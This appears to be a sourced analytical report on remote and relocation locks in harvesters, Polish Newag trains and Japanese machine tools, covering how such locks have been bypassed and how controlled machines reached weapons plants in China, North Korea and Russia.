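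CNN's story also covers only a short period. It appeared about two months into the occupation, and the machines had been in Chechnya for less time than that. As far as anyone has reported, the looters found the consultants themselves, and there is no sign that a state laboratory was involved. DTN thought the machines would be useless without "serious software hacking", and DW cited experts who believed that hacking could make them usable again. Copies of Deere's dealer software would have been an obvious thing to try, but it is unclear whether that software can release a theft lock. The display jailbreak that Sick Codes presented three months after CNN's story did not settle this.

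### Losing a season or losing the machine

A combine harvester earns its money in a few weeks each year, so how much a lock hurts thieves depends heavily on when they get past it. Suppose that the grain harvest starts in late June and that a stolen combine has fifteen working years left. If the thieves unlock it in early June, after a month's work, they lose only the consultants' fees. If they need until October, they miss the whole harvest but can still use the combine for the other fourteen years. A lock that holds until October therefore defeats an army that needs grain that summer, but only delays a thief who wants to sell the combine.

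Keeping a machine out of use permanently is much harder. The lock would have to withstand every attempt to bypass it for as long as anyone still wanted the machine, and in that time a dealer's tool might leak or a researcher might publish a flaw. Even if the lock held, the thieves could still sell the machine for parts, as CNN's contact pointed out. Parts pairing could make the electronic components hard to reuse, but it would not protect tyres or drive belts.

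A vendor or government that relies on a shut-off therefore needs to decide how long the lock must hold. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography tools, can reportedly disable its machines remotely. If other governments needed six months to respond to a breakout, a lock that held for six months would be enough, even if the state later got every tool running. The Melitopol report covers only two months, which is too short to show whether a lock would last that long.

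## Newag trains: hidden locks found by three researchers in Poland

It is unclear whether the consultants in Chechnya ever unlocked the Melitopol harvesters, but a Polish case that began the same spring is much better documented. An independent workshop overhauled several passenger trains and then could not get them to start. It hired three security researchers, who had one train running within about two months. They later reported that the trains' software contained hidden locks. The manufacturer, Newag, denies this and is suing them.

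### Eleven trains due for an overhaul

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, bought eleven of Newag's Impuls trains in 2016, according to *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* (2023), a talk by Redford, q3k and MrTick at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Each train needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. The warranty had expired by then, so the operator invited bids. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop, won with a bid of about $5.5 million for all eleven. Newag had asked for about $750,000 more, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), which draws on another talk the researchers gave that December.

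SPS signed the contract in September 2021 and had 60 working days per train, according to Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), a white paper giving the company's side of the dispute. The workshop took the first train apart, sent components to their makers for checks, and reassembled it following a manual of about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer then showed the train as ready to run, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors. The same happened with a second train. When SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of the failed trains to tow it, the working train stopped too, and nobody has explained why. Another workshop, in Szczecin, had a very similar breakdown after servicing an Impuls.

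By April 2022 both the operator and SPS were asking Newag for help. Newag asked SPS for more records. In late May Newag said that data from the train's black box showed interference with the software. It wanted the train brought to its plant in Nowy Sącz. SPS denied interfering and said the train had to stay where it was because SPS had applied for a court expert to inspect it.

Six of the operator's longest trains were out of service, and passengers were crowding into shorter ones. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 for each day a train stood in its workshop.

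### Two spare computers and a deadline

Someone at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking contests. Two of its members, Michał Kowalczyk (Redford) and Sergiusz Bazański (q3k), took the job together with Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick), who had experience in industrial automation.

The three researchers had a train that would not move, two spare on-board computers and the computer manufacturer's development kit, but no documentation for the computer or for the messages on the train's internal network. The kit could load software onto the computer but could not copy the existing software off it. When they loaded an older version onto one of the spares, that computer stopped responding, which left them with one spare. They eventually found another way to read the memory, one byte at a time. The processor was a type common in cars, but good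 tools for analysing its programs were scarce, so they had to improve one before they could make sense of what they had copied.

After about a month and a half, SPS told the researchers that the operator intended to end the contract in a week and have Newag repair the trains. The researchers no longer had time to understand the program properly, and they needed to get one train moving. They had copied the memory of computers from several trains, some working and some not, and they compared the copies. This was slow because almost every train had different functions and a different software version, but some stored values were set on one train and zero on another. The researchers could test their guesses at a desk, because a computer removed from its train would run for a while before detecting that the rest of the train was missing.

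The researchers found a promising combination with less than a day left. Then a capacitor burned out on their last working computer, apparently by chance. They built one good computer from the two damaged ones and configured it at 2 a.m., and one researcher took it to the workshop on a train that ran late. The Impuls still did not start, because they had forgotten one value. It finally started at 8:42, 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due. Lower Silesian Railways kept the contract.

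The first break took three people seven or eight weeks, or at most 24 person-weeks. The total was perhaps far lower, since Kowalczyk told the Congress audience that he worked for another company. The deadline probably shortened the work by forcing the team to accept a result it could not yet explain. It also meant that SPS might have lost the contract if one more part had burnt out.

Redford, q3k and MrTick write in the abstract of their December 2024 Congress talk, *We've not been trained for this*, that operators had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which the company could do in ten minutes. The operators had disclosed this at sessions of a parliamentary working group.

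Once the researchers knew which values mattered, they wrote a tool that removed the locks, and other operators whose Impuls trains would not run heard about it. BadCyber lists affected trains in Opole, Kraków, Zielona Góra, Szczecin and Warsaw, as well as one at the operator Koleje Mazowieckie. In their abstract for the 2023 talk, Redford and colleagues describe running one script on "a dozen trains". The bypass was therefore repeatable, although the tool alone was not enough for at least one train.

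### The conditions in the code

It took the researchers months more and hundreds of hours of work to find out why the trains had stopped. They analysed the software of 29 trains and found that 24 behaved in ways the official instructions did not mention.

One condition for locking a train was that it had sat idle for 21 days, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*. BadCyber describes a condition that required at least ten days inside certain areas on the map. Both accounts could be right, because the software differed from train to train. The program defined the areas as rectangles of latitude and longitude, which covered the sites of companies able to service trains, including Newag's rival PESA in Bydgoszcz. One rectangle covered one of Newag's own workshops, but with an extra condition attached, which the researchers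 took to be for testing.

A standstill is an unreliable sign that a train is in for an overhaul, because operators also park trains for other reasons. If the lock also checks the train's location, it is much less likely to disable a train parked in a siding.

The researchers also found a lock triggered by replacing a particular component, which the computer identified by its serial number. This is parts pairing, which Deere also uses on its tractors, though Deere's dealers know about it. Another train was programmed to fail after a million kilometres, when its major overhaul is due.

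One condition produced a false compressor fault. The program checked whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", since the train was due for servicing that month. But because the program tested the three numbers separately, the condition was true only from the 21st onwards in November and December. The train was out of service in late 2021 and returned in January 2022, so the fault first appeared on 21 November 2022. The train would not run, and the mechanics could find nothing wrong with the compressor. According to 404 Media, a train also had a compressor malfunction on 21 December, which fits the code. These breakdowns are good evidence for the researchers' reading because the railway's staff could see them without looking at the code.

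One train also carried a box labelled as a signal converter, which was connected to a mobile modem. The on-board computer sent the box the lock's status, and everything still worked when the box was removed. BadCyber presumes the box was there for remote communication. Someone could at least have used the modem to learn remotely that the train had locked.

Some trains had a built-in way to release the lock from the driver's cab. After the press reported that SPS had got an Impuls running, the trains received a software update that removed this feature.

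### Why a location stored in software is a weak lock

In a lock of this kind, the computer gets the train's position from a GPS receiver, compares it with the areas in its program and counts the days. If the condition is met, it stores a lasting record of this and no longer powers the motors.

The researchers changed the record but not the program. In *Newag admits*, an article about the court case, Woźniak compares this to changing the settings on a home router, which does not alter the router's software. The train's computer evidently could not distinguish values written by its own program from values written by an outsider.

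The researchers only needed to find out which values in the record to change, and the program stayed exactly as the manufacturer had supplied it. A hardware root of trust that only checked the program at startup would therefore not have stopped them. The chip would also have had to protect the record. It could do this by sealing the record with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so that any outside change could be detected. It would have to reject copies of the record from before the lock took effect, since these would carry a valid seal. Releasing the lock would then require a message signed by the vendor.

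Storing the locations in readable software also lets anyone who reads the program learn where the train will lock and have it serviced somewhere else. Even a well-protected chip depends on the position the GPS receiver reports, so it can work correctly and still act on a false position. Relocation locks on machine tools are instead meant to react to the move itself.

The compressor lock was harder to remove because it depended on the date and not on a stored value. Woźniak writes that the researchers left one such train, 31WE-015, unfixed, although BadCyber had reported earlier that the tool could repair every train. 31WE-015 locks on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocks itself on the first of the following month. Woźniak describes a legal obstacle to changing the software, which would have needed full recertification before the train could run on public tracks. A government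 that was already breaking an agreement would be unlikely to wait for recertification, but it would need to know whether the computer would accept an altered program, and this is not clear.

### Newag's denial and counter-claim

Newag says it has never built anything into its trains to make them fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. When the story broke, its president, Zbigniew Konieczek, suggested that competitors had interfered with the software, according to Railway Technology's *The story of the great Polish train hack*. The company also demanded that operators take the unlocked trains out of service, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*.

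The white paper argues that SPS took on work without the software or licence it needed, never asked Newag for either, and hired hackers as an unlawful shortcut. Newag says it had no motive for sabotage, since maintenance makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reliability record that helps it sell trains. It also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains in the past.

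The safety argument deserves some weight because a train's control system includes safety functions, and railways have a formal standard for developing and maintaining such software. Three outsiders without documentation could not have checked every effect of the values they changed. But Newag itself stated in its copyright suit that "No modified Software was installed" during the researchers' work. That limits the safety concern to a few stored settings. The statement is also very hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the researchers had introduced the locks.

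Newag's own chronology also casts doubt on the tampering theory. It records that Lower Silesian Railways reported "faults" on two trains before their overhaul. The chronology doesn't describe the faults, but if they were the ones blamed on SPS, SPS could not have caused them during the work. It also doesn't explain why other operators' trains stopped.

Newag cites a copyright warning on the cab display as proof that the researchers knew they were infringing its rights. Woźniak's evidence suggests that the warning appeared when a train was moving despite having stood for more than 21 days, the same period as in the lock. He asked Newag what triggered the warning, and the company replied that it did not know because it was not the author. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

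In May 2026 Newag told the news agency PAP that an independent expert from a research institution had audited the Impuls software at its request and had not confirmed the mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. The company named neither the expert nor the software versions. A clean result for the current version would be weak evidence of what was on the trains in 2022, especially as Newag had updated some of them. The researchers' account looks much more likely, though no court has confirmed it. Who wrote the lock does not affect how hard it is to defeat.

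### Lawsuits and inquiries

Newag's suit in the Warsaw District Court against SPS and the researchers became public in July 2024, when Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) covered it in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. At the first hearing, on 28 August, the judge rejected Newag's request for a closed trial. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) puts the claims at more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in a second suit in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to Newag's reputation. The claims total roughly €2.7 million.

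The copyright case depends partly on Top System, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, and that disabling a function can count as a correction. Newag argues that the researchers only changed a stored value, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile anything. Leaving the software unchanged avoided recertification but gave Newag this argument. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which value to change without studying the program. Newag also denies that SPS or the operator lawfully held the software.

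SPS complained to the Polish competition office in July 2022. Newag says the office had received a report with the GPS locations by that November, but considered the matter a civil dispute and did not open an antitrust case. According to Spider's Web, the office later started explanatory proceedings into Newag's market practices. Newag itself reported suspected tampering with the train's odometer record to prosecutors in June 2022, and interference with the control system to the Internal Security Agency and military counter-intelligence in April 2023. In December 2024, Redford and colleagues counted six official investigations, two of them criminal.

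In May 2026 the investigation into the breakdowns was still open and nobody at Newag faced formal accusations, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*. Newag's lawsuits were still running too. The company had also tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the affair in committee, but wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!* reported that a court in Tarnów rejected the suit because of her immunity. Newag then asked parliament to lift the immunity, and the committee due to consider the request cancelled its meeting.

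### What carries over to other machines

Three researchers got a train, a heavy and safety-critical machine, running in under two months, without the vendor's help and on a budget that a regional workshop could afford. A state could hire many more people, but that might not have sped up the work much, because the researchers spent weeks getting the program off the train's computer and had only two spare computers to experiment on. Ten more spares would probably have helped them more than the same number of extra analysts.

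The researchers also had some Impuls trains that still worked, and they found the right values by comparing those trains' memory with that of the disabled ones. If a vendor stopped all its machines in a country on the same day, researchers there would have no working machine to compare, unless someone had copied the memory beforehand.

If the researchers are right, the Impuls lock was also weak partly because it was secret and had to look like an ordinary fault. A lock that demanded a signed code from Newag would have been harder to defeat, but every mechanic would have known it was there. Manufacturers that openly acknowledge a shut-off can use the strongest protection their hardware allows. Secrecy did delay SPS, which looked for a mechanical or electrical fault before it considered the software. A government whose machines stopped during a dispute with the vendor would suspect the software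 on the first day.

The biggest difference is that the train needed little further work once the lock was open. SPS had just overhauled it, had the manual and could service it again. The mechanics and the software that controlled them were intact, so the train returned to service almost as soon as the lock was first broken. On a machine that needs the vendor's engineers to recalibrate it after every long stop, starting the computer at 8:42 would not have been enough to restore production.

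## Relocation locks on Japanese machine tools

Japanese machine tool builders disclose their relocation locks, unlike Newag, which denies that its trains contain location locks. The builders use a plate fixed to the machine to warn owners that it will stop if moved and to ask them to call the service office first, as JMTBA's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) shows. They introduced the locks to keep precise machines out of weapons programmes, and the trade ministry, METI, later wrote them into its export rules. The rules and the complaints about them are well documented, but there is much less public evidence of how long a lock would withstand a determined attempt to bypass it.

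### Why Japan controls five-axis machines

A computer-controlled machine tool follows a program that moves the cutter and the workpiece along several axes. Three axes allow movement left and right, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so the cutter can reach the part from almost any angle without anyone unclamping it and turning it over. Each reclamping adds a small error, which makes five-axis machines especially useful for curved parts with tight tolerances.

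Machine tools have both civilian and military uses. METI slides from June 2025 give car making as the civilian use and the manufacture of uranium-enrichment centrifuges as the use of concern. The export control criteria include how accurately a machine positions its cutter and how many axes it can coordinate. A 2013 METI notice on accuracy figures has a separate provision for some milling machines with five or more coordinated axes.

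A machine tool can be harder to get than the knowledge of how to use it. The New York Times reported that Abdul Qadeer Khan, regarded as the founder of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had allegedly offered machining programs for nuclear weapon parts on the international market. Vernyi, who edited the trade magazine American Machinist, points out in *Machine Tools as WMDs* that a buyer of these programs would still need a machine capable of the tolerances in them.

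An exporter can investigate a buyer before the sale, as DMG MORI does through documents and visits before applying to METI for a licence. Once the machine is abroad, the exporter mostly relies on a signed pledge. In the older Japanese form, the buyer promises to use the machine only for civil purposes and to get the exporter's written consent before moving, reselling or re-exporting it.

But a machine tool can work for decades and have several owners. In an invented example in Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, a dealer with a client in Iran offers a legitimate factory in Eastern Europe 25% extra for its new machine, no questions asked. A pledge from the first buyer might do little to prevent such a resale. In April 2025 METI acknowledged that exporters were finding it harder to confirm what general-purpose goods would be used for.

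JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) suggests that local dealers check on previously installed machines when they visit a factory on other business. They should see whether the machine is still there, whether its owner or use has changed, and whether another company in the building does military work.

### How the lock works

The owner of a moved machine has to get a password from the maker before it will cut again. The maker issues the password once it is satisfied about the new location and the user. On Mazak machines the password changes with every move, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), so the previous one won't work.

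The exporter, often a different company from the maker, must agree before the maker releases the password. Under a 2009 notice from METI, the exporter must first check whether the user is keeping its end-use pledge. DMG MORI also checks the coordinates on site.

Unlike the remote lock on the Melitopol harvesters, a relocation lock needs no network connection. It triggers automatically, even if the maker doesn't know the machine has been moved.

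The maker can't use a relocation lock to stop a machine that stays where it is. An owner can switch from car parts to weapon parts on the same factory floor, or sell the whole factory with the machine in place, without triggering the lock. A state that bought its machines lawfully could therefore break an agreement without encountering the lock, unless it moved them to a safer or more secret site.

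### What is public about the sensor

METI's 2009 and 2010 notices define the relocation detection device by what it must detect and don't specify a type of sensor. Makers describe their devices only briefly. DMG MORI, for instance, calls its own GPS-based.

Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) describes GPS and gyroscope sensors in a Mori Seiki milling machine. Moody repeated the story on Techdirt in *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, where readers disagreed about the details. One wrote that the gyroscope stops the machine, and that the GPS position must match the declared location when the owner enters the code. Another said there was no GPS, only a motion sensor that could not distinguish a move of six feet from a move to Iran. Both comments were anonymous, and each could be right about a different model.

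GPS is probably not enough to meet METI's conditions, because satellite signals are weak inside factories and a receiver would struggle to tell one floor from the floor above. A maker that guarantees to detect a move between floors therefore probably needs a motion sensor. Such sensors are poor at measuring distance, so a maker that must not miss a move has to accept some false alarms. This would explain why strong vibration can also trigger the lock.

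Public descriptions of the lock omit much of what an outsider would need to judge its strength. Machines are unplugged for transport, so the detector must either have its own power supply or detect a change when the machine restarts, but the descriptions don't specify which. They also don't specify whether the check runs in the main controller or a separate unit, or whether the machine verifies the password with a digital signature or a stored secret. Makers have good reason to withhold these details, but without them, the main public evidence that the locks work is the makers' own guarantees. No independent laboratory seems to have published a test.

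### From company devices to ministry rules

Makers introduced the first locks on their own initiative. According to Vernyi, the lathe supplier Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting relocation detectors in 2001 to machines exported to Asian countries, and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. In March 2007, after a run of suspected export violations and a year in which it had carried out 116 on-site inspections, METI issued a stern notice to exporters. In it, the ministry praised some machine tool companies for starting to introduce such devices.

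Mazak announced in December 2007 that it was fitting detectors to every new machine. American Machinist's report calls this the first use of the technology to prevent export violations, but Citizen had introduced its detectors six years earlier. Brian Papke, president of Mazak's American company, acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy and that buyers might worry about resale value. The resale concern was reasonable because the lock was meant to make some resales impossible.

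METI then began to reward makers for fitting the device. From 20 November 2009, buyers of certain machines with the lock could sign a lighter pledge. It let them move the machine within the same country without the exporter's prior consent, provided that the owner and the right to use it stayed the same. Under the old pledge, a dishonest owner might move the machine and never ask, but a working lock forces any owner to ask the exporter for a password after the move.

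The 2009 notice covered one subheading of an item in the nuclear section of Japan's control list. In October 2010, METI published a replacement that extended the same terms to the whole item, and it took effect on 18 October.

In a stock sale, a maker ships machines to a dealer abroad who holds them for later customers. These sales are risky because the exporter may not know the final user when it ships the machines. On 17 March 2014, METI published guidance that allowed stock sales to a large group of destinations only if the machines had relocation locks. This opened up stock sales to China and India, but it also required locks for several Southeast Asian markets where dealers had previously done without them.

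The latest benefit of fitting a lock is less paperwork for exporters. Since 28 May 2025, METI has let them ship locked machine tools to some countries under a special general bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once. METI evidently trusts the lock enough to relax its checks on individual sales, but only for selected destinations, so the change is little evidence that it would rely on the lock alone against a hostile buyer.

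The ministry tightened the rules for second-hand machines at the same time. Sellers other than the maker sometimes measure a machine's accuracy to show that it falls outside the controls. If the machine is less than 20 years old, they must now confirm the measurements with the maker and notify the ministry, according to slides from METI. The maker therefore has some influence even over used machines that have no lock.

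### What lawful owners pay

The best-known complaint comes from a user of Practical Machinist, a forum for machinists. According to *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), a blog post that retells the thread, the user's company had bought eight Mori Seiki milling machines, which stopped working after it moved them to another plant. Boing Boing's earlier account mentions only one machine and reports that permission could take a month. If all eight stood idle for 20 working days, with two eight-hour shifts a day, the company would lose 2,560 hours of machine time.

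The manufacturer may not be solely to blame. A commenter on the Boing Boing article blamed the long wait on a bad service company and wrote that the manufacturer's representative had quickly offered to sort it out. The month-long delay is therefore better treated as an example of what can happen when an intermediary fails than as the normal wait for a password.

The owner had apparently also heard that American law required the lock. Another Boing Boing commenter said that the maker fitted it only to machines from Japan and Germany, not to those built in the United States for American customers, which would be odd if American law required it. The Japanese rules are a more likely reason, although those from before 2014 gave makers an incentive to fit a lock but did not require one.

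Boing Boing claimed that makers also used the locks to help repossess machines from customers who fell behind on lease payments. The second commenter had never seen a report of this, and noted that a lock triggered by movement would be a poor way to enforce a loan. DMG MORI does name bankruptcy as a reason for its device, but says it is concerned that a third party might then use the machine for military purposes.

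A repairer with 20 years in the trade defended the locks on different grounds. He wrote that a machine needs full recalibration after a move. Without it, the machine may crash into itself and cause expensive damage that the maker has to cover under warranty. This risk justifies warning the owner, but less clearly justifies stopping the machine. Anyone who defeats the lock on a relocated machine also still has to realign it before it makes good parts.

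According to Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*, the company provides the relocation password, spare parts, manuals and repair visits once the owner has registered a move or resale. Someone who bypasses the lock to avoid registering may get the machine running but lose official support, which will matter more as the machine ages.

Under JMTBA's guide for users, an owner who has to move a machine because of a bankruptcy, merger, disaster evacuation or government order should contact the supplier, or the manufacturer if the supplier can't be reached. The guide has no further step for an owner whose manufacturer has also closed. One of Moody's readers had worked on machines 20 to 30 years old with controllers from companies that no longer existed, so some of today's locked machines may well outlast their manufacturers.

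Dealers and smaller builders also objected. In a February 2015 letter to METI, CISTEC, the industry body for security export controls, asked the ministry to drop the stock-sale requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Companies in its survey said the device would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on cost. Only certain people may enter the password, so a builder without a local service network would have to send someone from Japan.

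According to the letter, METI made the rule because users of stock machines kept breaking their pledges. CISTEC thought the ministry should punish the dealers responsible and leave the honest ones alone. That would be fairer, but it would only work after a breach was discovered, when an unauthorized user might already have the machine. CISTEC's point about cost is stronger. If a lock makes a small lathe too expensive to compete, the buyer may choose an unlocked foreign lathe, which can be moved without anyone knowing.

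### The industry's request of 2021

In October 2021 JMTBA and CISTEC sent METI a joint request about machines whose locks had tripped after users moved, resold or re-exported them without permission. They asked the ministry to treat these cases as ordinary requests for consent instead of breaches of the end-user pledge, and not to issue corrective guidance to the exporter. Exporters would submit three photographs, of the whole machine, the lock status and the serial number. JMTBA and CISTEC argued that a tripped machine cannot cut, so nobody can use it for weapons work and it poses no security risk.

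The two bodies conceded that machine tools accounted for most pledge breaches and called this a serious concern. The locks may partly explain the figure, because anyone who moves a locked machine without permission has to contact the maker to use it again, whereas moves of other controlled goods may go unnoticed. The request also covers breaches that occur while a user is still consulting the exporter, which suggests that at least some users acted out of impatience rather than criminal intent.

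The argument is sound for a user like that. The machine stands idle in its new location, the exporter checks the user and the maker issues a password. But the photographs show only that the machine could not cut on the day they were taken. There is no security risk only if the lock holds for as long as the machine is in the wrong hands and nobody replaces the controller. Repeating the photographs until the exporter had settled the case would have partly fixed this weakness.

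A tripped lock leaves the machine's frame, spindle and motors intact, and workshops routinely fit new controllers to old machine tools. One commenter in a Boing Boing forum thread, *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, suggested a new controller for a hobbyist whose dealer refused to unlock a used machine. The commenter thought the result would not be as good, but probably good enough. A reader of Moody's article warned that the job might also require new sensors and motors. Neither described a machine on which anyone had done it.

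A machine with a replacement controller may be accurate enough for a hobbyist but not for making centrifuge parts, because the new controller lacks the old one's corrections for the machine's geometry. Rebuilding these corrections is harder on a five-axis machine, where a small error in a rotating axis shifts the cutter by an amount that depends on the position of the other axes. METI's rules take account of such corrections. Its 2013 notice let some existing accuracy declarations stand for 18 months, but not if the machine gained correction functions that the declaration did not list.

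A smuggler with a single machine might give up at that point, but a state with a good measurement laboratory probably would not, especially if it had several identical machines and could reuse the work. It could also accept lower accuracy, using the converted machine for easier parts and its best machines for difficult ones. JMTBA and CISTEC's argument is therefore much weaker for the weapons programmes the locks are meant to obstruct than for careless owners.

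METI does not appear to have replied publicly. The breaches evidently continued, because JMTBA still covered them in its February 2025 export control courses, along with its members' efforts to reduce them. The courses had 540 attendees.

Nobody seems to have published a dated account of breaking a relocation lock, like the ones Sick Codes gave for Deere's display and Dragon Sector's researchers gave for the Polish trains. As with the Melitopol harvesters, the lack of reports is only slight evidence that the locks work. The machines found in weapons plants are better evidence of whether they do.

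## Export-controlled machine tools in weapons plants

Export-controlled machine tools have turned up in China's nuclear weapons laboratory and in more than 160 Russian arms plants, and at least two apparently reached North Korea. Relocation locks are meant to prevent this, but in each known case the evidence fits one of three other explanations better than it fits a technical bypass. The machine may never have had a lock, it may have stayed where the maker installed it and so never tripped the lock, or the maker may have unlocked it for a customer who lied.

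### China's nuclear weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics researches and manufactures China's nuclear weapons. In 2023, after a year's work, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that the academy had bought many Western machine tools. Nikkei's summary of the project, *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*, describes more than 900 bidding and contract documents that the academy had disclosed since 2022. The documents named dozens of Western companies and products. Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG MORI, OPS-Ingersoll and Heidenhain among the companies whose products may have ended up at the academy.

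The reporters also found photos and videos in Chinese state media of a man operating an advanced Japanese machine, and identified him as a technician at the laboratory. So at least one Japanese machine was running there, and any relocation lock it had was not preventing its use.

The academy could have acquired the machines without anyone breaking the relocation lock. It bought them through tenders, and Nikkei thought the trades appeared legal for the Western companies. In such a purchase, a Chinese supplier wins the tender, orders a machine or takes one from a dealer's stock, and has it installed. If the maker's agent sets it up at the laboratory, believing the customer is civilian, the lock accepts the laboratory as the machine's authorised location. If the supplier first registers the machine at a different address, moving it to the laboratory triggers the lock, and someone has to get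 a password from the maker under false pretences.

Some of the machines probably had locks, because since 2014 METI has allowed stock sales of controlled machines to China only if the machines have them. Others may have been too imprecise to be controlled, or built outside Japan and so not subject to METI's rules. Nikkei's summary does not mention locks, so it is impossible to tell how many of the academy's machines had a lock that someone avoided and how many never had one.

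The Japanese government treated the affair as a failure to check buyers. A METI official told Nikkei that the ministry wanted to make sure companies were doing what was necessary to prevent military use, according to MNI's *Nikkei gov't considering enhanced export controls on military related tech* (2023). In December 2023 Japan added the academy to its End User List, which warns exporters about organisations that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. IndraStra Global's *Japan Includes Chinese Nuclear Lab in WMD Concern List* (2023) reports that it was one of 36 additions. An exporter could hardly overlook the academy's name on an order after that, but the list is much less useful if a dealer puts another customer's name on the papers.

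### Six-axis machines for a tulip trader

*New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company's Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) describes how a European government gathered evidence that Shenyang Machine Tools, China's largest machine tool maker, had supplied two six-axis machines to North Korea in 2015. Later information suggested that there were more than two. Albright and Faragasso work for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear proliferation.

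Shenyang had built the machines itself but had imported their control units and software licences, which were on the control lists for nuclear and missile technology. The foreign supplier had sold Shenyang a batch of these on condition that it not re-export them to North Korea or other sanctioned states.

China refused to cooperate with the European criminal investigation and produced its own report. According to that report, three machines passed through several consignees to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, where a small tulip trader bought them for cash. The report named the trader as the end user and called the sale legal, but the trader had no storage facilities and no plausible need for the machines. The Chinese investigators apparently didn't try to find the machines, though their report confirmed, presumably unintentionally, that they had reached the border.

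Albright and Faragasso describe only one barrier, the promise not to re-export. They mention no relocation lock, and there is no reason to expect one, since the machines were Chinese and the Japanese rules did not apply. According to the European evidence, some company officials knew where the machines were going. With no lock to bypass, the smugglers only needed a seller willing to break a contract.

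A lock inside the control unit might have made a difference. It would have activated at one of the stops on the way to Dandong, and the buyers would have had to ask a European company for a password. They could have tried to fit another controller, but even China's largest machine-tool builder had needed to import this one, so North Korea would probably have struggled to find an equivalent. The country that supplied the controller stopped selling it to China, at least for a time. Neither the European Union nor the United States imposed sanctions over the case.

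### 1,400 Western machines in Russia

Russia's arms industry is the largest and best-documented case. Ukraine's military intelligence service (GUR) publishes a database of foreign machine tools it has identified at Russian weapons plants. The database listed 1,104 machines at 167 factories when it launched in August 2024, according to GUR's *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"* (2024). By October 2025 it listed nearly 1,400 machines at more than 160 plants, and *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, estimates that over 80% of them probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

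The estimate is based on the dates of the videos, leasing contracts and state procurement documents in which the machines appear. A separate analysis of Russian import records for 2017 to 2021 gives it some support. In both datasets, Germany is the leading European supplier, with about half of the total.

Before the war, Russia imported 70% to 90% of its computer-controlled machine tools, and no general ban applied to these sales. Makers could assume, or say they assumed, that a plant wanted to make car parts or household appliances. They delivered the machines, set them up and trained the operators.

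A relocation lock is triggered only when a machine is moved, so it does not prevent the use of a machine that the maker installed in the arms plant. If the 80% estimate is right, more than 1,100 of the identified machines needed no bypass. Many of them presumably had no lock, since German and other European makers were not subject to the Japanese rules. For the remaining machines, fewer than 280, a lock could have been an obstacle on the way into Russia.

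The share may be too high for the arms industry as a whole. GUR finds machines largely through footage and documents that the plants or their suppliers made public, such as a 2017 video of production lines at the weapons maker Kalashnikov. Plants that once publicized their imported machines now have good reason to hide newer ones, so recent arrivals are harder to find. The estimate also doesn't cover machines that were moved between Russian plants after delivery, and those moves could have triggered a lock too.

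### DMG MORI and its factory in Ulyanovsk

DMG MORI made more of the machines in the Ukrainian database than any other company. It also had its own factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. A machine assembled there and sold to a Russian customer doesn't cross a border, and the company's local staff can set it up.

In August 2024, in response to reports that its machines were still reaching Russian arms plants, DMG MORI (2024) denied past or present involvement in illegal exports to Russia. It could not, however, rule out that third parties had obtained machines or parts and delivered them there. The company said it was fitting more devices "to prevent unauthorized use through unauthorized relocation" and inspecting customers both at the time of sale and when it provided service and parts.

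The same statement describes sales by the manufacturer's own employees. DMG MORI announced its withdrawal from Russia in March 2022 but kept a few employees in Moscow for administrative work. An internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that these employees had sold 122 Russian-made machines on their own authority. The company said it had identified three buyers, all from the civil sector. Agentstvo's *One of the world’s largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) cites documents that cast doubt on the company's account of its exit. No relocation lock could have prevented the sales, whether or not senior managers knew of them.

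In February 2024 the Russian state took over the Ulyanovsk factory. DMG MORI says it had stopped all production and mothballed the plant to keep its technology from the Russian government. StateWatch reports that most of the former staff returned and that the plant had hired 40 workers by summer. It cites Russian media reports that the plant had produced its first computer-controlled machine by September. In autumn 2025 the plant reportedly exhibited copies of two DMG MORI models as its own.

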